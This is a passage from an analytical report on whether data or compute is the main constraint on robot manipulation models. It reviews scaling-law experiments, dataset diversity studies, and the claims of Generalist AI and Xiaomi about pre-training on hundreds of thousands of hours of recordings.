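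Many robot developers also lack such a reserve of compute. Of the 11 robot models in Epoch's dataset from 2024 and 2025, only five come from Meta, NVIDIA or Google DeepMind alone. The rest come from startups such as Physical Intelligence and Figure, or from university-led groups. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch. Even Xiaomi, citing its compute budget, used only about 20,000 of its 100,000 hours of data to test the effect of adding more. Xiaomi (2026) also writes that the scarcity of good data, "more than anything else", had limited how far robot models could scale, so a developer can be short of both compute and data.

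Xiaomi's statement agrees with Epoch's explanation that data are the main constraint, but it is an opinion, as is most of Epoch's evidence. Epoch relied on private correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, including a conference talk that contrasted the largest public robot datasets with the text used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The compute figures would look the same if the main constraint were clumsy robot hands rather than a lack of data.

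The totals may also be small mostly because robots need little language ability. In *how frontier ai models could leapfrog*, ameliakmichael argues that robot developers use small image-and-text models because these are already good enough for their jobs in a robot, such as understanding a command. If so, using the overhang to build a bigger backbone might not make the robot more dexterous.

Missing models are a more serious problem for the 1 percent figure. Epoch left out many models, and for most of the work it looked at, it could not clearly estimate compute to within a factor of about 30. One omitted model was Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind built on its general-purpose Gemini models. Epoch estimates that training Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If Gemini Robotics inherited that much compute, it would have used more than ten times as much as any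 2025 robot model in the dataset, and the gap would be closer to 30 times than to several hundred. It may have inherited much less, because developers often use a smaller version of a model to control a robot. Epoch also surveyed papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger training runs.

Speed is another constraint, because a robot has to react while things are moving. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) notes that delay and model size limit the use of leading reasoning systems in robots. *H-VLA* (2026) compares models with only 3.3 to 7.7 billion parameters. The need for speed helps explain why companies with plenty of compute train small robot models. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, if model size N is capped, a developer can use more compute only by increasing D, through new recordings or more passes over the old ones. A limit on model size can therefore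 make a shortage of data worse.

The biggest weakness in Epoch's argument is that the compute robot models can use now may differ from what they would need for human-level dexterity. A developer with 10,000 hours of recordings may have no use for Grok 4's compute budget, but might with a hundred times the data. Low compute use today is decent evidence that more compute alone would not help much now, but it is weak evidence of how much human-level dexterity will eventually require.

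Robot-specific training compute could grow about 5,000 times from its 2025 peak of 10^23 FLOP before it reached the level of Grok 4. That would be enough, for example, to train a model 70 times larger on 70 times as much data. Leading developers have typically reported 10,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings, so 70 times as much would be about a million hours. If the model had to stay at its present size to react quickly, using the same compute in a single pass over the data would take 50 to 100 million hours.

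## What do controlled experiments say about adding demonstrations?

Adding demonstrations usually improves a robot policy, but how much depends on what is new in them. Demonstrations recorded in new places help far more than repetitions in the same place, and when a task has tight tolerances, each further improvement takes many more demonstrations. Researchers found this by changing one part of the training data at a time. Very few have varied compute as carefully, so their experiments are stronger evidence that data matter than that compute is sufficient.

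### New situations or more repetitions?

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Each policy learned a single task. In one of the two main tasks, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad so that the mouse faces forward, sometimes after pushing it straight.

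People recorded the demonstrations with portable handheld grippers. For each task, the team used 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and a different object in each of 32 places, collecting about 120 demonstrations for each object or place. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or places, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations. Testers scored each stage of a trial, always with objects or places that the policy had not seen.

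The gap between the policy's score and a perfect score of 1 fell roughly as a power of the number of objects or places. When both varied together, the fits were:

Pouring: gap ≈ 1.07 × X^(−0.58)

Mouse: gap ≈ 1.26 × X^(−0.68)

Doubling the number of places, each with its own object, removes about 33 percent of the gap for pouring and 38 percent for the mouse task. New objects were easier to handle than new places. Training on eight bottles or eight mice was enough to score above 0.8 on unfamiliar ones in the same room.

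Extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32, or about 50 per place. In another dataset, with four objects in each of 16 places, scores levelled off at 800 demonstrations, although the team had collected more than 6,400. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made little difference to pouring once there were 16.

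Lin and colleagues then tested a recipe of 32 places, with one object in each and 50 demonstrations per object. In eight new places with new objects, the robot succeeded in 85 percent of trials at pouring and 92.5 percent with the mouse. With the same recipe, it succeeded in 87.5 percent of trials at folding a towel and 90 percent at unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for those last two tasks in one afternoon. These tasks are easier than Hugging Face's shirt folding, since the towel, for example, needs only one fold.

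Raising the score on the mouse task to 0.99 would take 1,191 places by the fitted formula, 37 times as many as the team used. That prediction is shaky because each fit has only six points and assumes that the gap to a perfect score can shrink to zero. *Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found instead that performance rose with the number of kinds of object in training but flattened towards a ceiling. The robots had to pick out the right item in clutter, for instance to press one of several similar buttons, and a box drawn on the camera image marked the target. The final policies succeeded about 85 percent of the time across four tasks.

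Lin and colleagues also tried different model sizes on a fixed set of pouring demonstrations, which is the basic test for a compute limit. Their policies use a pre-trained encoder to process camera images and a separate network to produce actions. Enlarging the encoder in two steps raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. According to the fitted formula for pouring, the same improvement from data alone would take demonstrations from about eight times as many places.

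But a larger encoder helped only with pre-training. The largest one scored 0.03 when trained from scratch. Enlarging the action network did not help, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 from smallest to largest. The policy seems to have lacked visual knowledge, which it could get from ordinary images, rather than capacity for learning movements, though this is only one task and one dataset.

### The price of precision

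Lin and colleagues expect more dexterous tasks to need more demonstrations, but did not test this. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the number of demonstrations needed grows as a task tolerates less error. They trained over 100 policies in simulation on three tasks: pushing a square peg into a square hole, stacking two slender blocks, and rolling a ball to a distant target. For the peg task, the precision P is the clearance between peg and hole, which they varied from 10 mm down to 4 mm.

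Their first law relates the success rate S to the number of demonstrations N at a given clearance:

log(1 − S) = a × log N + b

The failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, with different constants a and b for each clearance. With 1,000 demonstrations, the fitted values imply 77 percent success at 10 mm but only 31 percent at 4 mm. More data also helps less when the fit is tight, because the exponent a shrinks in magnitude from −0.72 to −0.19.

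The other law gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is a limit the policy could not reach with any number of demonstrations. As P approaches c, the fraction m/(P − c) grows without bound, and N grows even faster because the formula gives the logarithm of N.

For 90 percent success with the peg, m is 28.62, n is 7.42 and c is 2.35 mm. At a clearance of 5 mm this gives:

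log N = 28.62/(5 − 2.35) + 7.42 ≈ 18.22

Xu and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithms, but the fitted values for the two laws agree only if the base is 2. N is therefore 2^18.22, or about 305,000 demonstrations. The same calculation gives these figures for the other clearances.

| Clearance | Failures removed by doubling the demonstrations | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
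|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 39% | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 33% | 710 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 29% | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 22% | 1,900 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 12% | 7,300 | 28.5 million |

Recording 28.5 million demonstrations at half a minute each would take nearly 240,000 hours, more than ten times what leading developers have typically reported for all their tasks combined. However, Xu and colleagues trained on roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so most of the last column is a long extrapolation. The column for 50 percent success stays close to the tested range and still shows a seventeenfold increase in demonstrations between 10 mm and 4 mm.

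The evidence for a hard limit at 2.35 mm is weaker than the evidence for the steep rise. No peg had a clearance below 4 mm, and the team chose c by searching for the value that made the fitted lines straightest. The demonstration counts used to fit those lines were often extrapolated from the first law. A different curve might fit the same results without any limit.

Still, c depended on the set-up. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, almost the tightest clearance they tested. Varying only the positions of the objects, and not their sizes and angles, lowered it to 1.00 mm.

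Changing the demonstrator lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator was a program that made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98 percent of the time at 5 mm. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the team kept only the successful demonstrations. This probably helped because the corrections had paired similar-looking moments with different actions, leaving the policy no consistent action to learn. An engineer who saw only the first results might have collected hundreds of thousands more demonstrations, although a better camera view or a cleaner technique would have helped more.

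Model capacity did limit performance in one experiment, on the ball-rolling task. With the standard action network, success stayed low and did not improve predictably with more demonstrations. After the team substantially enlarged the network, the failure rate followed the power law almost perfectly. Extra data can therefore look useless because the model is too small to learn from it. Lin and colleagues found that a larger action network did not help with pouring, so whether a larger network helps probably depends on how complicated the motion is.

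The two studies also seem to disagree about repetition, since the peg policies kept improving with more demonstrations of the same task. The results probably differ because each demonstration in the simulator had different positions, angles and sizes, whereas Lin and colleagues' repeated demonstrations shared a place and an object.

Of these studies, Xu and colleagues' comes closest to testing dexterous skill, but it leaves out much of what makes dexterity hard. Their scripted demonstrators for the peg and the blocks read the exact position of every object from the simulator, so they did not hesitate or vary as people do. The simulated robot had a two-fingered gripper and handled only rigid objects. Nobody has yet tested the laws on a physical robot, where friction, worn parts and small calibration errors could raise c or change the shape of the curve. Each point on the graphs comes from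 a single training run, which took about 20 hours on an A100 chip.

### What an average over many studies can show

The exponents in these experiments range from −0.06, for stacking blocks at the tightest tolerance, to −0.84, for pouring water in new places. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) screened 327 papers on robot models and on language models used in robotics to find typical values. Only 13 percent of the papers contained any scaling experiment. Sartor and Thompson fitted a power law to the error rate in each experiment with at least three data points, then compared the exponents.

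| What increases | Number of fits | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | −0.217 | 24 times |
| Model size | 34 | −0.172 | 56 times |
| Compute | 24 | −0.105 | 736 times |

The table can't support the conclusion that adding data helps most and adding compute helps by far the least, although it appears to. The main reason is that all 24 compute fits come from one paper, which varied how many passes the training made over the data. Of those fits, 20 are for fine-tuning. The largest run used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for NEO-VLA's robot-specific training. The gain from more passes over a small dataset is a poor guide to the gain from training a larger model on new data.

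The fits are also weak. Sartor and Thompson's formula has three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through any three points that curve the right way, and many of the experiments had no more than three points. The typical data experiment varied the amount of data only tenfold. The averages also leave out the 13 percent of fits with exponents outside −1 to 0, including any where adding data or parameters made the robot worse.

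Pooling the exponents is also a problem because the papers define success differently and test tasks of very different difficulty. An exponent for a language model planning a sequence of steps is hardly comparable to one for a gripper picking up blocks. Sartor and Thompson acknowledge much of this and call for common benchmarks.

The most useful comparison in the meta-analysis is between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The average data exponent was −0.389 for tasks the model had seen in training and −0.155 for tasks it had not. Halving the error would take about 6 times as much data for familiar tasks and almost 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones. These averages come from only 15 and 27 fits, but the direction of the difference is plausible. Lin and colleagues found much steeper improvement in unfamiliar places, but they measured the amount of data by counting places, while most of the experiments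 in the meta-analysis counted recordings.

### When more variety makes a policy worse

Pooling every available dataset exposes a policy to more situations, but two studies suggest that some kinds of added variety help the policy and others make it worse.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared policies pre-trained on three selections from AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations from one type of robot. Each selection was a tenth of the collection. The first came from a few scenes, the second contained only the tasks most relevant to the tests, and the third was sampled from the whole collection. After identical fine-tuning on four tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich, the average scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively. The third selection scored highest even though it contained fewer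 examples of the skills in the tests.

Adding more of this varied data continued to help, but slowly. The average score was 0.28 without pre-training, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The fitted exponent is −0.08, so halving the remaining gap to a perfect score would take almost 6,000 times as much pre-training data. The fit is crude because it has only four points, and the point for no pre-training uses the amount of fine-tuning data in place of the amount of pre-training data. Even without the fit, going from 100,000 demonstrations to a million removed only about a fifth of the gap.

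Differences between demonstrators, however, hurt performance. Action chunks cover a fixed time, so a fast operator's chunk may reach the cup while a slow operator's stops halfway. The policy is then trained on conflicting actions for the same view. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the usual speed at each moment and re-timed the demonstrations to match it. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53 without any new recordings, matching the gain from using 2.5 times as much pre-training data.

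Adding data from other robots can also lower performance. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model on a public collection covering many robots, then added further datasets in stages. They fine-tuned each version on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. Without any robot pre-training, the success rate was 45.1 percent. The public collection raised it to 54.7 percent, but adding real recordings from other robots lowered it to 48.8 percent. Adding simulated data and recordings in a different control format raised it only to 50.0 percent. On a physical robot, where the operators did not know which version they were running, every pre-trained version beat the one without pre-training, but adding the simulated data lowered performance on several tasks.

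Wang and colleagues conclude that data from dissimilar robots interfere with each other in training, but too little computation could explain part of the drop in performance. Their standard schedule has 240,000 updates with 256 examples each, or about 61 million examples, while the full mixture contains about 180 million. If every mixture had the same schedule, each added dataset reduced the training time spent on the collection that worked best. Distinguishing interference from this dilution would require training the larger mixtures for longer. In Kripner and Straka's chess experiment, extra demonstrations similarly helped only after many more updates.

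Shi and colleagues found that pre-training on one type of robot can be enough even when the model will be used on another. They compared a model pre-trained on AgiBot World with one pre-trained on a mixture that included the test robot. With 125 fine-tuning demonstrations per task, the mixture model did slightly better. With 250 the two performed equally well, and with more than that the single-robot model did better. The datasets differ in quality as well as variety, so this doesn't show that mixing robots is harmful in itself. The results suggest that developers can't assume an hour of data from one dataset is as useful as an hour from another, which makes any scaling law based on hours hard to apply to new data.

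### Where should extra computation go?

All of these experiments vary the data while holding the model more or less fixed, or the reverse. The comparison that bears most directly on compute and data varies both under a fixed budget. Researchers train small models on many examples and large models on few, so that every run uses the same computation C, and see which has the lowest error. Repeating this for several budgets shows how the best model size N and the best amount of data D grow:

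N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

For language models, the standard result is that model size and data should grow equally fast, so a and b are both about 0.5. If a were larger, a developer with more computation should mainly train a bigger model, whereas if b were larger, they would mainly need more data.

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, using 8.6 years of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a fast multiplayer video game. Some of their models learned by imitation to predict the player's next action from the screen, while others, called world models, learned to predict what the screen would show next. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) did the same for driving at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They used 447,000 hours of human driving to train 84 models to predict how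 the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene would move. The table shows what ten times the computation would call for.

| Model | a | b | Growth in model size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game imitation, each image split into 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
| Game imitation, each image as one input | 0.66 | 0.34 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Game world model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
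| Game world model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.37 | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Driving | 0.63 | 0.44 | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |

The two imitation models learned from recordings of the same game, yet their best splits of compute between model size and data are nearly opposite. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to how much computation each model does per action. One model turns each image into 540 tokens and processes 556 inputs to predict one action, while the other processes a single input. The extra computation lets even a small network learn a complicated rule, so a larger network becomes worthwhile only with many examples.

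Part of the apparent reversal comes from a difference in fitting methods. The figures for the single-input design come from the best runs at each budget, but the other design's runs were too short for that method, so Pearce and colleagues fitted a formula to its training curves. Applying the same formula to the single-input design gives an almost even split, with a at 0.47 and b at 0.53.

As the compute budget for driving models grows, the best model size grows with an exponent about 1.5 times that of the amount of data. These exponents describe how the best split between model size and data changes with the budget, but they don't determine the split itself. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, at any given budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so much more of the computation went into processing examples. They suggest that this is partly because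 of rare situations on the road, and that collecting more data may matter more for driving than for language.

The driving study also tested whether lower prediction error led to better behaviour. After brief fine-tuning, the models drove in a simulation where their actions affected what happened next. Failures, which were collisions or progress far above or below a human driver's, fell steadily as pre-training compute increased. Cowling also found that lower error went with more success within one kind of robot policy, but not across kinds.

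Imitation may still reach a plateau that other training methods avoid. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that imitation policies in a driving simulator improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes. Policies trained by trial and error on at most 10,000 scenes had far fewer collisions.

Driving is an imperfect stand-in for manipulation. Waymo's models received lists of road edges, traffic lights and the positions of nearby vehicles, so they did not have to interpret camera images. Manipulation also requires touching objects in the right way, whereas driving requires avoiding them.

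No comparable measurement seems to exist for manipulation policies. Pearce and colleagues used 14 days of recordings from a real robot arm, but only to train small world models. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fits a scaling law to robot data but holds model size constant, on the grounds that the task or the available backbone usually determines it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, includes Generalist AI's company-scale pre-training in its evidence on scaling. It lists a power law in data and the finding that small models stop improving, but no best split.

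A best split for robots would also mean something different from one for language models. *Physical AI* points out that the usual calculation assumes that every unit of data is equally informative, that computation is the only resource used and that lower error means a better model. Robot recordings overlap heavily, and C leaves out the time spent producing them. Including that time can change the best plan a great deal, as in Bryant and Liu's example.

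A first measurement for manipulation could require relatively little extra testing. Lin and colleagues already had three sizes of image encoder and datasets covering 1 to 32 places. Training one policy for each combination would produce 18 policies, and testing each one 40 times would add 720 trials to the 15,000 they ran. They would also have to vary the length of training.

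## Does skill keep improving with hundreds of thousands of hours of experience?

Skill keeps improving up to the largest datasets anyone has tried. Five large studies from 2025 and 2026 compared policies pre-trained on different numbers of hours, and in all five the robots did better with more hours. None reached a point where further hours stopped helping. But the improvement is slow. In the studies that give figures, ten times the data removes at most about half of the failures. Most of these studies also used more compute for the larger datasets, so they measured the combined effect of data and compute.

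Two companies have drawn opposite conclusions from such results, although their measurements conflict much less. Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that robotics is "no longer limited by data", while Xiaomi concluded in July 2026 that the volume of data is the main bottleneck.

### Recording skill without robots

The largest datasets consist of recordings from handheld grippers and similar devices. Generalist AI pre-trained GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, entirely on recordings from low-cost devices that people wear. It had over 500,000 hours of these recordings by April 2026. Xiaomi has more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data from over 1,700 settings, including homes, shops and factories.

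*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* labelled its 100,000 hours of recordings automatically, because there were too many to describe by hand. Software cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and a 27-billion-parameter image-and-text model described how the scene changed in each one. The labelling took about two weeks.

Handheld recordings could be a poor substitute for teleoperation if the device tracks the hands badly. In *HiFi-UMI*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources of data using a handheld device they built to locate each gripper to within about 3 millimetres. They post-trained three existing models on four tasks, including folding a shirt and inserting a remote control into a box. Each model was trained once on handheld recordings alone and once on teleoperation of the test robot alone. Over 160 trials per version, the handheld versions scored 2.5 points lower, 3.1 points higher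 and 0.6 points lower than their teleoperated counterparts, and chance could easily produce these differences.

However, the handheld versions had about 3,200 demonstrations per task, compared with about 300 for the teleoperated ones. Each handheld demonstration may therefore be less useful, but it is much quicker to record. The robot also had the same gripper and wrist cameras as the handheld device, so a robot with different hands might need more recordings of its own. Xiaomi still included over 7,200 hours of real-robot data in its post-training collection.

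### GEN-0 and the small models that stopped improving

For GEN-0, Generalist AI pre-trained models on different portions of a 270,000-hour dataset. It then post-trained them on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pre-training data lowered the prediction error on all 16. Generalist AI describes the relationship with a power law:

L(D) = (Dc/D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next action after post-training, and D is the number of recorded action sequences used in pre-training. Dc and α are fitted constants. Each doubling of D multiplies the error by 2^(−α).

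Generalist AI's formula lacks the term E, which sets a minimum error in the standard scaling law, so it predicts that the error approaches zero with enough data. That can't be right if people do the same task in slightly different ways each time. The formula may still fit well over the range the company measured. But Generalist AI proposes using it to predict how well a model trained on a billion action sequences would handle clothes, and the formula is likely to underestimate the error that far beyond the measured range.

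The company measured prediction error and also tested robots in blind comparisons. With only 5.6 hours of recordings of the task itself, more pre-training raised the average success rate. The best results, up to 99 percent on some tasks, came from combining all 270,000 hours of pre-training data with over 550 hours of task recordings. Even after that much pre-training, about a hundred times as much task data still helped.

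GEN-0's most distinctive result comes from testing models of different sizes on a long task that Generalist AI had kept entirely out of training. The 1-billion-parameter models stopped improving early, while the 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept improving, and the largest did best. The company calls the stall "ossification" and notes that researchers have seen it in much smaller language models, with around 10 million parameters. It suggests that physical intelligence has a higher computational threshold than language, and links this to Moravec's paradox.

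The standard scaling law already predicts that small models will stall, without any threshold. As the amount of data D grows, the data term B/D^b shrinks towards zero and the error flattens at E + A/N^a, which is higher when the model size N is small. A threshold would show up as a sudden change at some model size, but Generalist AI reports no sizes between 1 and 6 billion parameters, where the change would have to be. The comparison with language models is also weak. Any model will stall with enough data, so the size at which stalling appears depends on how much data each group used.

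The result is still good evidence that a model can be too small for its data. A developer with a dataset like Generalist AI's needs a larger model, and therefore more compute, to benefit from it.

### Is robotics "no longer limited by data"?

Generalist AI bases this claim on its supply. In November 2025 it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week to a collection that was already far larger than earlier real-world datasets. It also said that its training system could absorb 6.85 years of experience a day:

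6.85 × 8,766 ≈ 60,000 hours a day

270,000 / 60,000 ≈ 4.5 days for one pass over the dataset

The system could process in one day what the company's collectors took six weeks to record. A single pass would also take little compute by the standards of leading AI models. If 1,000 H100 chips did the work at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 4.5 days, roughly 1/3,000 of what xAI used for Grok 4. The number of chips is a guess, but even ten times as many would use only about 1/300 of Grok 4's compute in the same time.

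The claim is reasonable if it means that Generalist AI has enough data to train large models, but wrong if it means that more data would no longer help much, because the company's scaling law predicts lower error each time the amount of data doubles.

Generalist AI also says the quality and variety of data matter more than volume. Its figures compare eight pre-training datasets from several suppliers, some recorded while people did specific tasks and others while they did whatever they liked. On each of three groups of test tasks, the worst dataset's prediction error was less than 5 percent above the best one's. Those differences are too small to support the claim on their own.

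In the same comparison, how well a dataset ranked depended on the measure used. One dataset gave the highest prediction error in two of the three groups and the second highest in the other. But in two of the groups it had the best score on reverse KL divergence, which measures how far a model's actions stray from those in the recordings. Generalist AI thinks a model with high prediction error but low reverse KL divergence may be a better starting point for learning by trial and error.

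### From 64 to 99 percent

Generalist AI released GEN-1 in April 2026. The company reports success rates on three tasks for GEN-1, GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 with no pre-training. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
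| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The averages that Generalist AI advertises exactly match the results for these three tasks, so they cover only a small and favourable selection. The company acknowledges that other tasks it attempted do not reach 99 percent. It also shows long runs without a failure, such as packing blocks 1,800 times and folding 86 T-shirts. The block run is strong evidence of reliability, but the T-shirt run is weaker evidence because a robot that failed once in 50 attempts on average would still fold 86 in a row about one time in six.

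The rise from 19 to 64 percent is the more informative comparison because it comes from adding pre-training to the same kind of model. The rise combines the effects of the recordings and the computation used to train on them.

Generalist AI used more data, more compute and better pre-training methods for GEN-1 than for GEN-0. It also added human guidance, new techniques for running the model, and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through its own attempts. These results don't show how much each change contributed.

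More data is very unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. The dataset less than doubled, while the success rate rose from 64 to 99 percent. At the rate of improvement in Xiaomi's experiments, the extra data would have raised it to only about 70 percent. Better methods and practice on the particular tasks probably account for most of the rest.

GEN-1 also weakens an argument for using a backbone pre-trained on web data. Black and colleagues argued that a large model trained from scratch on robot data would overfit. Generalist AI trained GEN-1 from scratch on its half a million hours, so a pre-trained backbone no longer seems necessary with that much data.

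### Eight months of pre-training

*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that Generalist AI's next model, from August 2026, averaged a 59 percent success rate on ten new tasks after a single demonstration, with no further training. With five minutes of recordings per task and ten training updates, the rate rose to 83 percent.

The best clue to what produced this comes from *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. It reports that pre-training ran continuously for over eight months, during which the number of updates the model needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to none. At 60,000 hours of recordings a day, eight months of training could cover about 14 million hours, or about 29 passes over a 500,000-hour dataset.

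The true number of passes is probably lower, since the dataset has probably grown and a larger model would process recordings more slowly. Even so, the company with the largest known dataset of this kind appears to be using far more computation per recorded hour than one pass requires, which suggests that extra computation still helps.

This is only indirect evidence, because Generalist AI has not disclosed GEN-1.5's size, its total data or its full training recipe. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, cautioned that learning from one demonstration depends on how close the new task is to the pre-training data. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) said the ten tasks were fairly simple. Even if the model had never been tested on opening a jar, its pre-training data may include thousands of hours of people opening containers.

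### Xiaomi's comparison of data and model size

Xiaomi ran the clearest experiment of the group, because it varied data and model size separately and tested the results on real robots. It pre-trained versions of its middle-sized model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper data, and a smaller and a larger model on all 20,000 hours. Every version then had the same post-training, as did one built from the image-and-text backbone without this pre-training.

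The robots stored shoes, packed bags, organised tables and tidied sofas. Post-training covered all four tasks, but the test rooms and objects were new.

| Parameters | Hours of pre-training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | 0 | 26% |
| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79% |

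The first 2,500 hours raised the success rate by 27 points, and the next 17,500 added 22. Success on the shoe task rose most, from zero without pre-training to 75 percent with all 20,000 hours.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* doesn't report how many trials these tests used. The shoe results for the three model sizes were 58, 75 and 92 percent, which matches 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12, so each model may have had only a dozen trials on that task. If each model had about 50 trials in total, chance alone would often produce gaps of nearly 10 points. Chance could therefore explain the 4-point gap between the two larger models and the 6-point gap between 10,000 and 20,000 hours, but the gain from 26 to 75 percent is much too large for that.

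Xiaomi also didn't hold compute equal, since each pass over a larger dataset takes more computation, and it stopped training early on the two smallest datasets because the error on held-out recordings had started to rise. Kripner and Straka's chess robot kept improving while its held-out error more than doubled, so stopping early may have made small datasets look somewhat worse than they are.

In Xiaomi's experiments, doubling the data and doubling the model reduced failures by similar proportions. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours cut the failure rate from 31 to 25 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. Increasing the model from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters cut it from 25 to 21 percent, or about a sixth. Either change roughly doubles the training computation, so at this scale the two were about equally good uses of compute. Xiaomi's conclusion that data is the main bottleneck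 is based instead on prediction error, which differed more between datasets than between model sizes.

Small differences in prediction error can lead to large differences in success, because a robot has to get many steps right in a row. If a task has ten steps and the robot performs each one correctly 95 percent of the time, it completes the task in about 60 percent of trials. At 97 percent per step, it completes about 74 percent. Those figures are close to the results for Xiaomi's two smaller models.

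Part of the gain from a larger model may come from its larger backbone, however, and not from the robot training.

### What would 99 percent take?

Xiaomi's failure rates of 47, 31 and 25 percent at 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 hours roughly follow a power law with an exponent of −0.3, so ten times the data halves the failure rate. By that rule, training on all 100,000 hours would bring the success rate to about 85 percent, and reaching 99 percent would take close to a billion hours. A fit to three points can't support a prediction so far beyond the data, but it suggests that general pre-training will not make robots reliable by itself.

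Training on the task itself is much more efficient. Xiaomi fine-tuned its full model on four new tasks, including refilling a printer with paper and loading a washing machine. Its success rate was 75 percent with an average of 9 hours of recordings per task and 85 percent with 36 hours. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 reached 40 and 53 percent with the same recordings. Xiaomi's model did better with 9 hours per task than π0.5 did with 36, though the two models differ in more than their pre-training.

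Each task had only ten trials, so the fall in success at refilling the printer, from 70 to 60 percent with more data, was a difference of one trial. A study of dexterous manipulation with blind tests, listed in *Physical AI*, also supports the overall pattern. In that study, pre-training cut the task data needed by a factor of three to five, though results without fine-tuning on the task were mixed.

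### Slower progress on broader tests

Wu, Lu and colleagues (*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, 2026) pre-trained their model, LingBot-VLA, on teleoperated recordings instead of handheld ones, using 3,000 to 20,000 hours from nine types of two-armed robot. Success on 25 tasks rose throughout that range, and the trend was similar on each of the three types of robot they tested.

Yet the finished LingBot-VLA model averaged only a 17 percent success rate on a benchmark of 100 tasks, even after post-training on 130 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 averaged 13 percent. On one type of robot, LingBot-VLA succeeded in every trial of one task but failed every trial of many others. These results come from a fixed list of tasks and 22,500 trials across all the models, so they are a better guide to general skill than GEN-1's 99 percent on three chosen tasks. They also show that steady improvement can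 start from a very low success rate.

Two studies from autumn 2026 show how success improves with more data. Both trained world-action models, which predict the robot's movements and what its cameras will show next. *UniWAM* (2026) reports average task completion, which gives partial credit, for models trained on up to 5,000 hours of robot data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports success rates on new tests for up to 30,000 hours. The last column of the table assumes that the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of data. For UniWAM, it uses the gap to full completion as the failure rate.

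| Model | Hours compared | Result | Failures removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% success | 50% |
| UniWAM | 250 to 5,000 | 0.35 to 0.67 completion | 41% |
| GE-Act 2.0 | 300 to 30,000 | 17% to 44% success | 18% |

The differences may come more from the tests than from the models. GE-Act 2.0 also improved unevenly, rising from 17 to 27 percent over the first 5,000 hours and to 44 percent at 30,000. Its developers say they did not use the same amount of computation for each dataset, so longer training could explain part of the later rise.

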